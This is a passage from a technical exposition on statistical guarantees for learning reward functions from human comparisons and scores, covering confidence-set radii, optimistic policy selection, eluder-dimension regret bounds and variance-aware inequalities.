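   log E_Q[exp(g(θ))] ≥ E_P[g(θ)] - KL(P‖Q),

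   where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Setting g to minus the log-loss gives

   L_t(θ*) ≤ E_P[L_t(θ)] + KL(P‖Q) + log(1/δ).

This holds for all rounds and all distributions P at once, so P may depend on the labels. Bounds of this form are called PAC-Bayes bounds.

3. Let P be uniform over a copy of Θ that is shrunk towards the maximum-likelihood weights by a factor c, between 0 and 1. Convexity ensures that the copy lies inside Θ. Its volume is c^d times that of Θ, so the divergence is exactly d log(1/c).

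4. Bound the loss on the copy. No point in it is more than 2Sc from the maximum-likelihood weights. If G_t is the most that the total log-loss can change per unit of distance, the average loss on the copy is at most 2ScG_t above the minimum. (Lee and colleagues write L_t for G_t, and β_t² for what is here β_t.)

Together, the steps give a radius of log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2ScG_t. A smaller copy has less prior probability, and a larger copy includes worse candidates. The best choice is c = d/(2SG_t), or c = 1 if that is smaller, which gives

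β_t = log(1/δ) + d log(max(e, 2eSG_t/d)).

For binary labels, Lee and colleagues bound G_t by (1 + S/2)(t - 1). With d = 10, S = 5, t = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the shrunken copy is about 3,500 times smaller than Θ in every direction. The radius is then 94.6, of which 81.6 comes from the divergence, 10 from the copy's worse fit, and 3 from log(1/δ).

That bound on G_t is somewhat loose. The slope of the log-loss on one label is the predicted probability minus the label, which is at most 1 in absolute value. G_t is therefore at most t - 1. This tighter bound reduces the radius to 82.1, the same as with the best cover. The next table compares the two constructions in other rounds, using a cover with scale 0.01, which suits a run of 1,000 rounds.

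| Round | Cover with scale 0.01 | Average over a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 172 | 105 |
| 100,000 | 1,072 | 128 |

For linear rewards, averaging does not beat a cover in the round for which the designer chose the cover's scale. The advantage of averaging is that c can change with t, because step 2 holds for every P simultaneously, while a cover uses the same scale in every round.

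The published radius also depends on S only through a logarithm, so doubling the reward range adds at most about 2d log 2 to it. The best earlier radius of this type for binary labels, from a previous paper by the same group, multiplied log(1/δ) by S.

*Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) applies the same radius to a learner that receives both single-answer feedback and comparisons. G_t is then the sum of one part for each kind of feedback. A comparison can add twice as much to G_t as a judgement of one answer, because the difference between two feature vectors of length 1 can have length 2. Doubling G_t adds d log 2 to the radius, or 6.9 with ten weights. Numerical scores with Gaussian noise have no upper limit, so the formula that Lee and colleagues give for their G_t holds only with high probability, and the designer must set aside part of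 δ for the chance that it fails.

### How far apart published radii are

Bakhtiari and colleagues also give a radius for the logistic model, with constants:

β_t = 5/2 + 60(3S + 1) [d log(1 + 8ST) + log((e + log(1 + t))/δ)].

For the same case, with T = t = 1,000, the bracket is 111.2, close to Lee and colleagues' 94.6. But the factor in front of it is 60 × 16 = 960, so the radius is about 106,800.

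A set with this radius still contains every candidate after 1,000 rounds. When rewards lie between -5 and 5, the log-loss on one label is at most log(1 + e^5) = 5.007, so any candidate's total is at most about 5,000, which is less than the radius. If the radius is recomputed for longer runs, it still exceeds the largest possible total until there are about 28,000 labels. For a candidate whose log-loss exceeds that of f* by 0.1 per label on average, the expected excess exceeds the radius of Lee and colleagues after about 940 labels and that of Bakhtiari and colleagues after about 1.8 million.

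For comparisons, Ben Yahmed and colleagues use a radius adapted from this result, with 60(2S + 1) as the factor. In the four-candidate example, where S is 2, their formula gives a radius of about 2,000 instead of 4.38. Removing f2 by comparing A with B would then take about 4,400 labels instead of 10. Order-of-magnitude notation doesn't show such differences, because all these radii grow like d log t for linear rewards.

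Bakhtiari and colleagues' radius is larger, but they don't assume that a logistic model generates the labels. A label can be any number from 0 to 1, such as the share of five raters who approve of an answer, as long as its mean is σ(f*(x)) for some f* in the class. They point out that methods such as Lee and colleagues' rely on the likelihood ratio being a martingale, so those methods only apply to labels that the model generates.

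This advantage is smaller than it appears. The mean of a 0-or-1 label determines its whole distribution, so a binary label with the right mean follows the logistic model. The smaller radius still gives coverage when outcomes are fractional. Each factor of the ratio is a convex function of the outcome, so its average is at most the average for a binary label with the same mean, which is 1. The ratio is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is at most its current value, and Ville's inequality still applies. Bakhtiari and colleagues use nearly the same convexity argument in their proof, for the square root of the ratio.

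The larger radius guarantees a limit on how well a reward function can fit the data by luck, which coverage alone does not. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this limit to conclude that every member of the set predicts well. Some of the factor of 960 is avoidable, because the proof rounds its constants up for convenience.

### How small a radius could be

The standard benchmark is Wilks' theorem. For a fixed number d of weights and a large, regular sample, twice the gap in log-loss between the true weights and the best-fitting ones approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For ten weights and δ = 0.05, this gives a radius of 9.2, about a tenth of Lee and colleagues' radius.

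Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, determine what replaces this benchmark when the sample is finite and may be irregular. They consider n binary labels on feature vectors that nobody chose in response to the labels, and prove coverage with a radius of

d log(en/d) + log(1/δ).

They need no bound on the weights. They measure the gap from the lowest value that the loss approaches, so the set is well defined even when one answer has won every comparison and the best-fitting weights are infinite. With three or more weights, they also construct feature vectors for which the radius must be of this order, so the logarithmic factor is unavoidable in the worst case. For independent Gaussian feature vectors the factor disappears, and a radius of order d + log(1/δ) is enough if n is at least that large.

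| Radius for d = 10, S = 5, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 labels | Value | Learner may choose what to label from past labels | Covers all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilks' approximation | 9.2 | no | no |
| Chardon and colleagues | 59 | no | no |
| Lee and colleagues | 95 | yes | yes |
| Bakhtiari and colleagues | 107,000 | yes | yes |

The radii of Lee and Chardon differ by 36. The loose bound on G_t accounts for 12.5 of this, and the remaining 23 is d log(2S), which comes from the bounded reward range in the averaging argument. The result of Chardon and colleagues avoids both terms, but it requires all the feature vectors to be fixed in advance, so it can be used by an offline learner that analyses its comparisons once but not by an online learner. They note that the standard guarantees for sequential logistic prediction depend on the size of the true weights, so the usual way to handle adaptive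 choices reintroduces a dependence on the reward range.

### Radii computed from the learner's own predictions

All the radii so far come from formulas that a designer can evaluate with little or no reference to the labels, so they must allow for unfavourable data. Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, instead compute the threshold from the data. Before each label arrives, the learner fits an estimate to the earlier labels and records the probability that this estimate gives to the new one. Let P_t be the total log-loss of these predictions. The confidence set is

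F_t = {f in F : L_t(f) ≤ P_t + log(1/δ)}.

The coverage proof replaces the fixed candidate in the likelihood ratio with the running sequence of estimates. Each factor still has expected value 1 because the learner chooses each estimate before seeing the corresponding label. A single application of Ville's inequality then gives a guarantee for all rounds at once, without a union bound, a cover or a prior.

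The size of the class still matters, because an estimator with more to learn makes more mistakes while learning. Relative to the smallest loss in the class, the radius is log(1/δ) plus P_t - L_t(f̂_t), the extra loss from predicting each label before seeing it. Suppose the learner compares only A and B, and estimates A's chance of winning as (wins so far + 1)/(comparisons so far + 2). If A wins 9 of 12 comparisons, the predictions lose 7.96 whatever the order of the wins, while the best fixed probability, 0.75, loses 6.75. Adding the difference of 1.21 to log(1/δ) = 3.00 gives a radius of 4.21. With 90 wins in 120 comparisons, the radius is 5.31. These radii allow for every possible reward difference between A and B, and the formula uses neither S nor d.

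A poor estimator leaves coverage intact but can make the set useless. If the learner predicted with the raw win rate, it would give A a 100% chance after one early win, and the next loss would make P_t infinite. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore penalise large parameters when fitting the estimates. They also give less weight to labels that the estimate is likely to predict badly because it has little relevant data. For Gaussian scores with noise variance ν², the weight is ν²/(ν² + b²), where b is the estimated bias of the prediction. Weighting a label raises its factor in the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which cannot raise the factor's average above 1, so the coverage proof still works.

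Their simulations used scores, counts and survival times, but no comparisons. Learners with these sets had the lowest regret among the methods with proven coverage, and did about as well as methods with hand-tuned radii. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on binary feedback, where it performed about as well as their own. Lee and colleagues' method had the lowest regret when S was 8 or 10, but they ran only ten repetitions per setting and call for broader tests.

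Running estimates and averages over a prior are instances of one method. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) shows that any rule for predicting the next label gives a valid radius, equal to log(1/δ) plus the rule's extra loss relative to the best candidate in hindsight. The averages in the earlier proofs correspond to a rule that predicts with a weighted mixture of all candidates and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well. If someone has proved a limit on a rule's extra loss, the learner can use that limit in the radius without running the rule.

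Mixtures can also give better guarantees than rules that commit to one estimate per round. For linear rewards with Gaussian scores, Clerico and colleagues find that the best guarantees for such rules give a radius of order d (log t)² + log(1/δ), while mixtures achieve d log t + log(1/δ).

*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) lets the learner choose a new mixture in every round by any method that uses only past data. Putting all the weight on one estimate gives the unweighted version of the sets of Emmenegger and colleagues. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) applies this approach to medical imaging, with ensembles of neural networks and diffusion models as the mixtures. Checking whether an image belongs to the set takes one evaluation of its likelihood. If the assumed noise model is correct, coverage holds however poorly the networks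 predict, but poor predictions enlarge the set. For comparisons, an ensemble of reward models could serve as the mixture, and f* would not need to be one of its members.

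## How does the width of the set bound the loss of the chosen policy?

Suppose the radius is large enough that F_t contains the true reward. If the learner acts on the most favourable reward function in F_t, its suboptimality in each round is at most the width of F_t at the pair it is about to compare. The bound depends on how the learner uses the set, because a learner can still choose badly when its set contains the true reward.

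### The one-round inequality

Here f(π) is the average reward that f assigns to the answers of a policy π, π* is the best policy under the true reward f*, and π₀ is a fixed reference policy. Round t has three steps.

1. For every policy π, the learner computes the optimistic advantage, which is the largest value of f(π) - f(π₀) over all f in F_t.
2. It picks the policy π_t with the highest optimistic advantage. Call the reward function that attains it f_t.
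3. It shows the labeller one answer from π_t and one from π₀ to the same prompt, then adds the label to the data.

P-OMLE, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues, follows this scheme with a single stored behaviour as the reference. If the learner didn't subtract f(π₀), it might favour a reward function only because that function adds a constant to every answer.

If coverage holds, the suboptimality of π_t satisfies

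f*(π*) - f*(π_t) = [f*(π*) - f*(π₀)] - [f*(π_t) - f*(π₀)]

≤ [f_t(π_t) - f_t(π₀)] - [f*(π_t) - f*(π₀)]

≤ ω_t(π_t, π₀).

The first line adds and subtracts f*(π₀). The second holds because the learner maximised over all policies and all rewards in the set, including π* and f*. The third holds because f_t and f* both belong to F_t, so their values for the pair differ by at most the width.

The best policy π* appears only on the left of the inequality, so the learner needs data about the policy it chose but not about π*. If that policy loses 0.5, then two members of the set disagree by at least 0.5 about the pair that the labeller is about to judge, so the label will give evidence about a comparison the set has not settled. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), also by Russo and Van Roy, makes the same point about scores: an optimistic learner has a large loss only when its confidence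 bound is loose at the chosen action, and it can then expect to learn a lot from the result.

The four-candidate example illustrates this. The true reward is f1, which gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and -1, and the reference is B. At the start, f4 gives C an advantage of 2 over B, while no candidate gives A an advantage of more than 1, so the learner picks C, the worst answer under the true reward. The table shows the run, assuming every label adds its average amount to each candidate's log-loss.

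| Labels | Pair compared | Width | Suboptimality | Candidate removed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | C with B | 4 | 2 | f4 |
| 6 to 14 | A with B | 2 | 0 | f2 |
| 15 to 40 | A with B | 1 | 0 | f3 |

The mistake lasts five rounds because it leads to the comparisons that rule out f4. The total regret is 10 and the widths add up to 64, so the bound holds but is more than six times the actual regret. Most of the excess comes from rounds in which the learner already picks A but has not yet ruled out f2 and f3.

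When policies are random, the learner compares one drawn pair of answers instead of two averages. The width between the averages is at most the average width over the pairs it might draw, so the inequality still holds in expectation. Over T rounds, the widths of the drawn pairs can sum to less than expected. Since no width exceeds 4S, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits this shortfall to 4S√(T log(1/δ)/2) with probability at least 1 - δ.

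### Why a greedy learner has no such bound

A greedy learner picks the policy that is best under the maximum-likelihood candidate. Suppose f4 is the true reward, so C is the best answer, with a reward of 2. Many comparisons between A and B have ruled out f2 and f3, but f1 and f4 fit the data equally well because they agree about A and B.

The learner then compares C with B once. C should win, but with probability 12% it loses, and the log-likelihood of f1 then exceeds that of f4 by log(0.731/0.119) = 1.81. A greedy learner then picks A, the best option under f1, and compares it with B in every later round. Those labels never close the gap, so the learner never tries C again and has a loss of 1 in each of those rounds.

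The width for A and B is zero, but the suboptimality is 1. The second line of the proof fails because f1 gives A an advantage of 1 over B, which is less than C's true advantage of 2. An optimistic learner with the same labels would still pick C, because f4 is only 1.81 behind the best candidate and so stays in the set, whose radius is 4.38. The learner would stop picking C only if f4 left the set, and under the coverage guarantee the probability of that is at most 5% over the whole run.

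### When both answers have to be good

A fixed reference is a poor choice when users see both answers. In the first example, B is 1 worse than A, so showing B in every round adds 0.5 per round to the average regret, however well the learner picks its own answer. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the obvious fix, treating the pair as one action and the preference as its reward, makes the problem worse. The learner then learns to show one good answer and one very bad one, because that pair produces the clearest preference.

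Their own rule first discards every policy that is not optimal under any reward function in the set. From the remaining policies, the learner plays the two with the largest width between them. The proof again takes a few lines. Let π be either of the two. Some f in the set ranks π at least as high as π*, so f(π*) - f(π) ≤ 0, and therefore

f*(π*) - f*(π) ≤ [f*(π*) - f*(π)] - [f(π*) - f(π)] ≤ ω_t(π*, π).

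If coverage holds, π* is also among the remaining policies. The width between π* and π is therefore at most the width of the pair that the learner plays, so the played pair's width bounds the loss of both policies in that pair. In the example with only f1 and f4 left, the learner compares A with C, the best answers under the two candidates.

### Adding up the widths for linear rewards

If each round's loss is at most that round's width, the regret is at most the sum of the widths. The remaining step is to show that the widths cannot all stay large. For linear rewards, this follows from the elliptical potential lemma, which has a short proof using determinants.

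Take the case of scores, with the ridge ellipsoid of radius α. Scores fix the level of the rewards, so no reference is needed, and the learner picks the answer with the highest possible reward. Its loss is at most 2α√u_t, where

u_t = φ(x_t)ᵀ Λ_t⁻¹ φ(x_t)

and Λ_t is the design matrix before round t. The number u_t is large if the features of the new answer point in a direction with few earlier scores.

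The new score adds φ(x_t) φ(x_t)ᵀ to the design matrix, which multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + u_t. After T rounds,

Σ log(1 + u_t) = log(det Λ_{T+1} / λ^d) ≤ d log(1 + T/(dλ)).

The last step uses the trace of the matrix to bound its determinant. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the trace is at most dλ + T, and for a given trace the determinant is largest when all d directions have equal weight. The log of the determinant, and therefore the total contribution of surprising answers, grows at most logarithmically in T.

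If λ is at least 1, each u_t is at most 1, and then u_t ≤ 2 log(1 + u_t). The sum of the u_t is therefore at most 2d log(1 + T/(dλ)). The widths involve square roots, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the sum of T square roots is at most √T times the square root of the sum. So if coverage holds,

regret ≤ 2α √(2dT log(1 + T/(dλ))),

with α taken at its final, largest value. According to *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, analyses by Dani and colleagues and by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues each imply a bound of this order on the summed widths. Since α grows like √(d log T), the regret grows like d√T up to logarithms, and the average loss per round shrinks like d/√T.

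For comparisons, the difference between two feature vectors takes the place of φ(x), and the bound gains a factor of κ.

### The eluder dimension

Other classes have no determinant to track, so the proof uses Russo and Van Roy's eluder dimension instead. A query z is a single answer when the feedback is a score and a pair of answers when it is a comparison. The reward, or reward difference, that a reward function f assigns to z is f(z).

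The definition has two parts. A query z is ε-independent of the queries z_1 to z_n if the class contains two functions f and g with

Σ (f(z_i) - g(z_i))² ≤ ε² but |f(z) - g(z)| > ε.

Otherwise z is ε-dependent on them. The eluder dimension d_E(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε' ≥ ε, every query is ε'-independent of all the queries before it. At each step of such a sequence, two functions in F can have nearly the same values on all the earlier queries and still differ by more than ε' on the next one.

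The definition imitates linear algebra, where the dimension of a space is the length of the longest sequence of vectors with none a combination of the earlier ones. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, bound the dimension for several classes. With finitely many possible queries, it is at most their number, since repeating a query cannot surprise the learner. For linear rewards with d weights, it is of order d log(1/ε). (Versions of the dimension that account for the slope of the sigmoid are often smaller for comparisons.)

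The lemma that links this dimension to the widths needs one fact about the confidence set: any two of its members f and g satisfy Σ (f(z_i) - g(z_i))² ≤ B over the queries so far. For the ridge ellipsoid, B is 4α². For the log-loss set, each member's probabilities are within 2β_t of the true ones in summed squares. Any two members are then within 8β_t of each other, and B is at most 8κ²β_t. The lemma says that the width exceeds ε in at most

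(B/ε² + 1) d_E(F, ε)

rounds. Osband and Van Roy prove a version for learners that update their set only between episodes. If the set changes after every label, the proof has two halves.

The first half shows that the width at a new query cannot be large if the query depends on too many separate groups of earlier queries. Suppose the width there is above ε, so some f and g in the set differ by more than ε at the new query. If the new query is ε-dependent on a group of earlier queries, the squared differences between f and g on that group must sum to more than ε². With K separate groups like this, the total exceeds Kε². The total is at most B, so K is less than B/ε².

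The second half shows that many rounds with large widths would produce many such groups. We place the queries with width above ε, in order, into K boxes, adding each query to a box whose contents it is ε-independent of. Each box then contains an ε-independent sequence, so it holds at most d_E queries. After at most K·d_E queries, the next one is ε-dependent on the contents of every box. A list of N queries must therefore contain one that depends on at least N/d_E - 1 separate groups. Combining this with the limit on K gives the lemma.

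To get from the number of large widths to their sum, sort the widths from largest to smallest. By the lemma, if k is greater than d_E, the k-th largest width is at most √(B d_E/(k - d_E)), unless it is below 1/T. Summing over k gives

Σ ω_t ≤ 1 + 4S d_E + 2√(B d_E T),

with the dimension taken at precision 1/T. The term 1 covers the widths below 1/T, and the next term covers the d_E largest widths, each at most 4S. Since B is proportional to the radius β, the sum is of order √(d_E β T) for large T, apart from the factor κ for comparisons.

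For linear rewards, the general bound is looser than the one from the determinant argument. With ten weights, S = 1 and a precision of 1/1,000, Osband and Van Roy's formula gives an eluder dimension of about 775, while the matching quantity in the elliptical potential bound, 2d log(1 + T/d), is 92. The leading term of the general bound is therefore nearly six times larger, so the determinant argument is the better choice whenever it applies.

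### Comparisons can surprise for longer than scores

The eluder dimension of a class can rise when the learner sees only differences. Wang and colleagues handle the unknown constant by adding a free shift to every function. For linear rewards, this is equivalent to adding one weight. For an arbitrary class, their bound is much worse, because it raises the original dimension to the power 1.5 and multiplies the result by the reward range divided by ε.

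Kausik and colleagues state a much tighter bound, that taking differences multiplies the eluder dimension of any class by at most 9 if the original class's dimension is measured at precision ε/2. A small example contradicts this. Take 100 candidates and 101 answers, both numbered from 0. Candidate i gives answer i a reward of 10i + 1 and every other answer a reward of 10i. Any two candidates differ by at least 9 on every answer, so one accurate score is enough to identify the right candidate, and the eluder dimension at precision 1/4 is at most 2.

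Now suppose the learner compares each answer with answer 0. Candidate i predicts that answer i is better than answer 0 by 1 and that all the others tie with it. Candidates 99 and 100 agree about answers 1 to 98 but disagree about answer 99, and the same argument works at every earlier step. The dimension of the differences at precision 1/2 is therefore 99, above the claimed limit of 18. The scores were informative only because of the constants, which the learner cannot recover from comparisons, so bounds for comparisons should use the dimension of the differences.

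### Why a small class can still be hard

A small radius does not guarantee fast learning, because a class of reward functions can be easy to cover even when the results of some queries give no information about one another.

Suppose there are a million answers, and candidate reward function i gives reward 1 to answer i and 0 to all the others. The radius for this class is only log(1,000,000/0.05) = 16.8. Predicting a reward of 0 for randomly chosen answers would almost always be correct, but the learner has to find the one answer with reward 1, and each score of 0 rules out only one candidate. Even without noise, the learner needs about 500,000 tries on average.

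Learning from comparisons makes the search even slower. When the learner compares a bad answer with an equally bad reference, the labeller is equally likely to choose either. Under the candidate reward function that rates the tested answer higher, that answer had a 73% chance of being chosen, so each label adds an average of 0.12 to the candidate's excess log-loss. Ruling out one answer then takes about 140 labels.

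The eluder dimension of this class is 999,999, which correctly reflects the difficulty. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives a more extreme example, in which the good action can be any number between 0 and 1, and every algorithm suffers the maximum loss in every round. Good bounds therefore need both measures. The covering number limits how far chance can mislead the learner about the data it has, and the eluder dimension limits how often the learner meets a query that its data do not cover.

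A problem can have a large eluder dimension and still be easy for some learners. Suppose we add 20 clue answers to a class with 2²⁰ (about a million) ordinary ones, and each clue's reward is 0 or 1/2 depending on one binary digit of the good answer's number. A learner could then identify the good answer from the clues' 20 noiseless scores. An optimistic learner never tries the clues and instead searches the ordinary answers one by one, because a clue's reward is at most 1/2 and some untried answer might still have a reward of 1.

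Foster and Rakhlin treat such failures of optimism as a reason to change the algorithm. Their decision-estimation coefficient measures how much exploration any learner needs for a given class. Unlike the eluder dimension, it gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm.

### From regret to one policy

Regret adds up the losses of T policies, but a developer usually wants to deploy one. The simplest solution is a mixture that, for each new prompt, draws a round between 1 and T at random and answers with that round's policy. The mixture's value is the average of the T policies' values, so its suboptimality equals the regret divided by T.

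A developer who draws one round at random and keeps its policy gets the same guarantee in expectation, but that policy's loss may be above average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that its loss is more than ten times the average is at most 10%.

If the learner can compute its widths, it does better to keep the policy from the round with the smallest width between π_t and π₀. If coverage holds, the suboptimality of that policy is at most its width, which is at most the average width.

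To find how many labels guarantee an accuracy of ε, set the bound on the average loss equal to ε and solve for T. The leading term of the eluder bound gives

T = 4 B d_E / ε².

For comparisons, this count is at most 32κ²β d_E/ε². Wang and colleagues' label count has the same main factors: κ², the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the number of candidates. For scores, Kausik and colleagues obtain the product of the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the covering number, divided by ε². With d linear weights, the eluder dimension and the logarithm are both of order d, so the count grows as d²/ε². Doubling the number of features or halving the allowed loss therefore requires about four times as many labels.

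### What the bound says for ten features

Constants decide whether these bounds mean anything in practice. Take scores with linear rewards, d = 10, λ = 1, S = 1, noise of standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.05. The radius after T scores is

α = 1 + √(2 log 20 + 10 log(1 + T)),

and the bound on the average suboptimality is 2α√(20 log(1 + T/10)/T).

| Rounds | Radius α | Bound on average suboptimality |
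|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 5.9 |
| 19,000 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 13.9 | 0.15 |

Rewards lie between -1 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 2. For the first 19,000 rounds, the bound is above 2 and adds no information. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.2 takes about 4.9 million scores, and 0.1 takes about 24 million. Halving the guaranteed loss takes nearly five times as many scores, rather than four, because the logarithms in the bound also grow.

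Better constants help only a little. The figure for 1,000 rounds falls from 5.9 to about 4.2 if we use the determinant itself in the radius and replace the factor 2 in u_t ≤ 2 log(1 + u_t) with the smallest valid value, about 1.44.

An ordinary estimate can do far better with the same number of scores. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1 and every feature vector of length 1 is available as an answer. If a learner collects 100 scores in each of ten perpendicular directions and then picks the answer that looks best, that answer loses about 0.04 on average. Comparing this loss with the figure of 5.9 is unfair, because the regret bound counts losses during learning, and this learner chose badly in most of the 1,000 rounds. Still, the comparison shows that 5.9 is a poor measure of how much a learner knows after 1,000 scores.

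The bound is so large because it covers every case that the assumptions allow, with any true weights and any sequence of available answers, including sequences where new directions keep appearing just as the learner has learned the old ones. The Cauchy-Schwarz step is exact only if the widths are equal in all rounds, but in an ordinary run they fall quickly once the learner returns to the same few answers. The proof also counts the full width as loss in every round, even when the chosen answer is already the best. The scaling does carry over to practice, and it explains why the loss per round must eventually shrink and how the number of features affects the speed.

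After 1,000 rounds, a learner can get a useful bound by computing the actual width at its chosen answer, even though the bound on the average loss is still vacuous. Suppose its optimistic choice is an answer that has a feature vector of length 1 and that it has already scored 500 times. The width there is at most 2 × 9.7/√501, or about 0.86, so if coverage holds, that answer is within 0.86 of the best one.

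## What do variance terms gain, and what does a wide reward range cost?

The bounds so far allow for labels as noisy as a coin flip, but many labels are more predictable. If a labeller prefers A to B 98% of the time, nearly every comparison has the same outcome, and an inequality that uses the variance of the labels gives a much tighter limit on chance errors. However, such labels also give little information about the size of the reward difference.

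### Freedman's inequality

Suppose the learner collects t comparisons and adds up the differences between the labels and their true probabilities. By the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which allows data to be chosen adaptively, this sum is at most √(t log(1/δ)/2) with probability at least 1 - δ. The bound uses only the fact that each label lies between 0 and 1.

Freedman's inequality, from 1975, also uses the variance of each label given the history. If these variances add up to at most v, the sum is at most

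√(2v log(1/δ)) + b log(1/δ)/3,

where b is the most by which any one term can exceed its mean. The last term allows for rare but large surprises.

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 comparisons in which either option is equally likely to win, the variances sum to 250. Hoeffding's bound is 38.7 and Freedman's is 39.7, so using the variance gives no advantage. If one option instead has a 98% chance of winning each comparison, the variances sum to 19.6. Freedman's bound falls to 11.8, while Hoeffding's is still 38.7.

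### How the variance term is absorbed

The confidence set requires a limit on how well a wrong candidate can fit the labels by chance. The excess log-loss of a candidate f is its log-loss minus that of the true reward f*. O is the total excess on the observed labels, and E is the expected total given the pairs compared. If f is in the set and coverage holds, O is at most the radius. The proof must derive a limit on E from this limit on O.

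Reward differences lie between -2S and 2S, so f can be wrong about a difference by at most 4S, and its excess loss on one label varies over a range of at most 4S. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

E ≤ O + 4S √(t log(1/δ)/2).

This limit grows like √t. In the eluder argument, the summed squared errors of the set's members could then also grow like √t, and the regret bound would grow like T^(3/4) instead of √T.

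Freedman's inequality avoids this if the loss satisfies the variance condition, which requires the variance of the excess loss to be at most a constant c times its mean. For comparisons, let g be the candidate's error in the reward difference of a pair, and p the true win probability. The excess log-loss equals g times the label plus a constant, so its variance is g²p(1 - p). Its mean is at least g²p(1 - p)/(2 + |g|), so the condition holds with c = 2 + 4S. In the four-candidate example, f2 is wrong by 2 about the reward difference between A and B, which gives a variance of 0.786 and a mean of 0.462, a ratio of 1.7.

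Some losses lack this property. Suppose the learner counted wrong guesses of the winner instead of using log-loss. On a pair where A wins 50.1% of the time, a candidate that always picks B makes on average 0.002 more mistakes per label than one that always picks A, but the variance of the difference is almost 1. The ratio of the variance to the average difference grows without limit as A's win probability approaches 50%.

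With the variance condition, the rest takes three steps. Let V be the sum of the variances of the excess losses.

1. Before any optimisation, Freedman's inequality has a free parameter λ between 0 and 3/b. For any fixed λ, with probability at least 1 - δ, every round satisfies E - O ≤ λV/(2(1 - λb/3)) + log(1/δ)/λ.
2. Replace V with cE and set λ = 1/(c + b/3). The first term on the right is then at most E/2.
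3. Move E/2 to the left side and double the result:

E ≤ 2O + 2(c + b/3) log(1/δ).

The number of labels no longer appears. The next table compares the two limits on E for a candidate that fits exactly as well as f*, so O = 0. The table uses S = 2, δ = 0.05, c = 10 and b = 8.

| Labels | Hoeffding's inequality | Freedman's inequality with the variance condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 310 | 76 |
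| 10,000 | 979 | 76 |
| 100,000 | 3,096 | 76 |

The same inequality also proves coverage. Since E is never negative, O is at least -(c + b/3) log(1/δ), so f fits better than f* by at most (c + b/3) log(1/δ). A union bound over the candidates or a cover then gives a radius that grows at most logarithmically with the number of labels.

Bakhtiari and colleagues use this argument for a broader family of losses and labels. They prove the variance condition for log-loss with c = b + 4, where b now bounds the excess loss itself. Their radius multiplies the logarithm by 15(2b + c), which equals 60(3S + 1) when b = 4S, and this factor makes their radius so large. For Bradley-Terry labels, the steps above need a factor of only 2 + 16S/3. When S = 2, this is 12.7, compared with 300 in the radius of Ben Yahmed and colleagues. These steps also need no union bound over ranges of the accumulated variance,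 because a single λ works in every round.

### Predictable labels carry little information

Less noise is always better for scores. If a rater's scores have no noise and rewards are linear in d features, d well-chosen scores determine every reward. Less noise does not always help with comparisons, because the variance of the label, p(1 - p), is also the slope of the sigmoid at the true reward difference.

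To estimate that difference from n comparisons of the same pair, the learner can observe the win rate and invert the sigmoid. The win rate has a standard error of √(p(1 - p)/n). Inverting the sigmoid divides this error by the slope, p(1 - p), which leaves 1/√(n p(1 - p)). As the outcome becomes more predictable, the standard error of the win rate shrinks, but the slope shrinks faster, so the estimate gets worse.

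The constant κ is one over the smallest possible slope. For rewards between -S and S, the largest difference is 2S, so κ is about e^(2S).

| Largest reward difference (2S) | Win probability | Slope and variance | κ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 238 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 57 | 1,415 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 405 | 10,100 |
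| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 551,000 |

At S = 5, κ already exceeds 22,000, so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy includes a factor of κ², or about 485 million.

Low variance can still help if the goal is to predict probabilities. An expected excess log-loss of 0.001 per label allows an error of about 0.022 when the win probability is 50%, but only about 0.005 when it is 1%. Low variance therefore reduces regret measured in probabilities but increases regret measured in rewards. Papers that use different units can appear to disagree about whether a flat sigmoid helps or hurts.

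Variance terms also keep κ out of the radius. If Hoeffding's inequality uses each label's own error g instead of the worst case 4S, its limit on E, like Freedman's, does not grow with t. But Hoeffding's inequality then involves the sum of g², while E controls only the sum of g²p(1 - p), and bounding the first sum by the second introduces a factor of κ. With S = 5, δ = 0.05 and O = 0, Freedman's inequality limits E to 172 and Hoeffding's limits it to about 730,000.

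### A learner that adapts to the variance

In *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Di, Jin and colleagues (2023) designed a learner whose regret bound depends on the variances of its labels. They assume linear rewards and a known, increasing function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Their algorithm, VACDB, keeps a separate estimate of the weights in each of several layers. The uncertainty of a pair in a layer is √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the two feature vectors and Λ is the layer's own design matrix. Each round begins in layer 1 with all the available answers, and layer ℓ applies these rules:

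- If some remaining pair has uncertainty above 2^(-ℓ), the learner compares that pair and adds the label to layer ℓ only.
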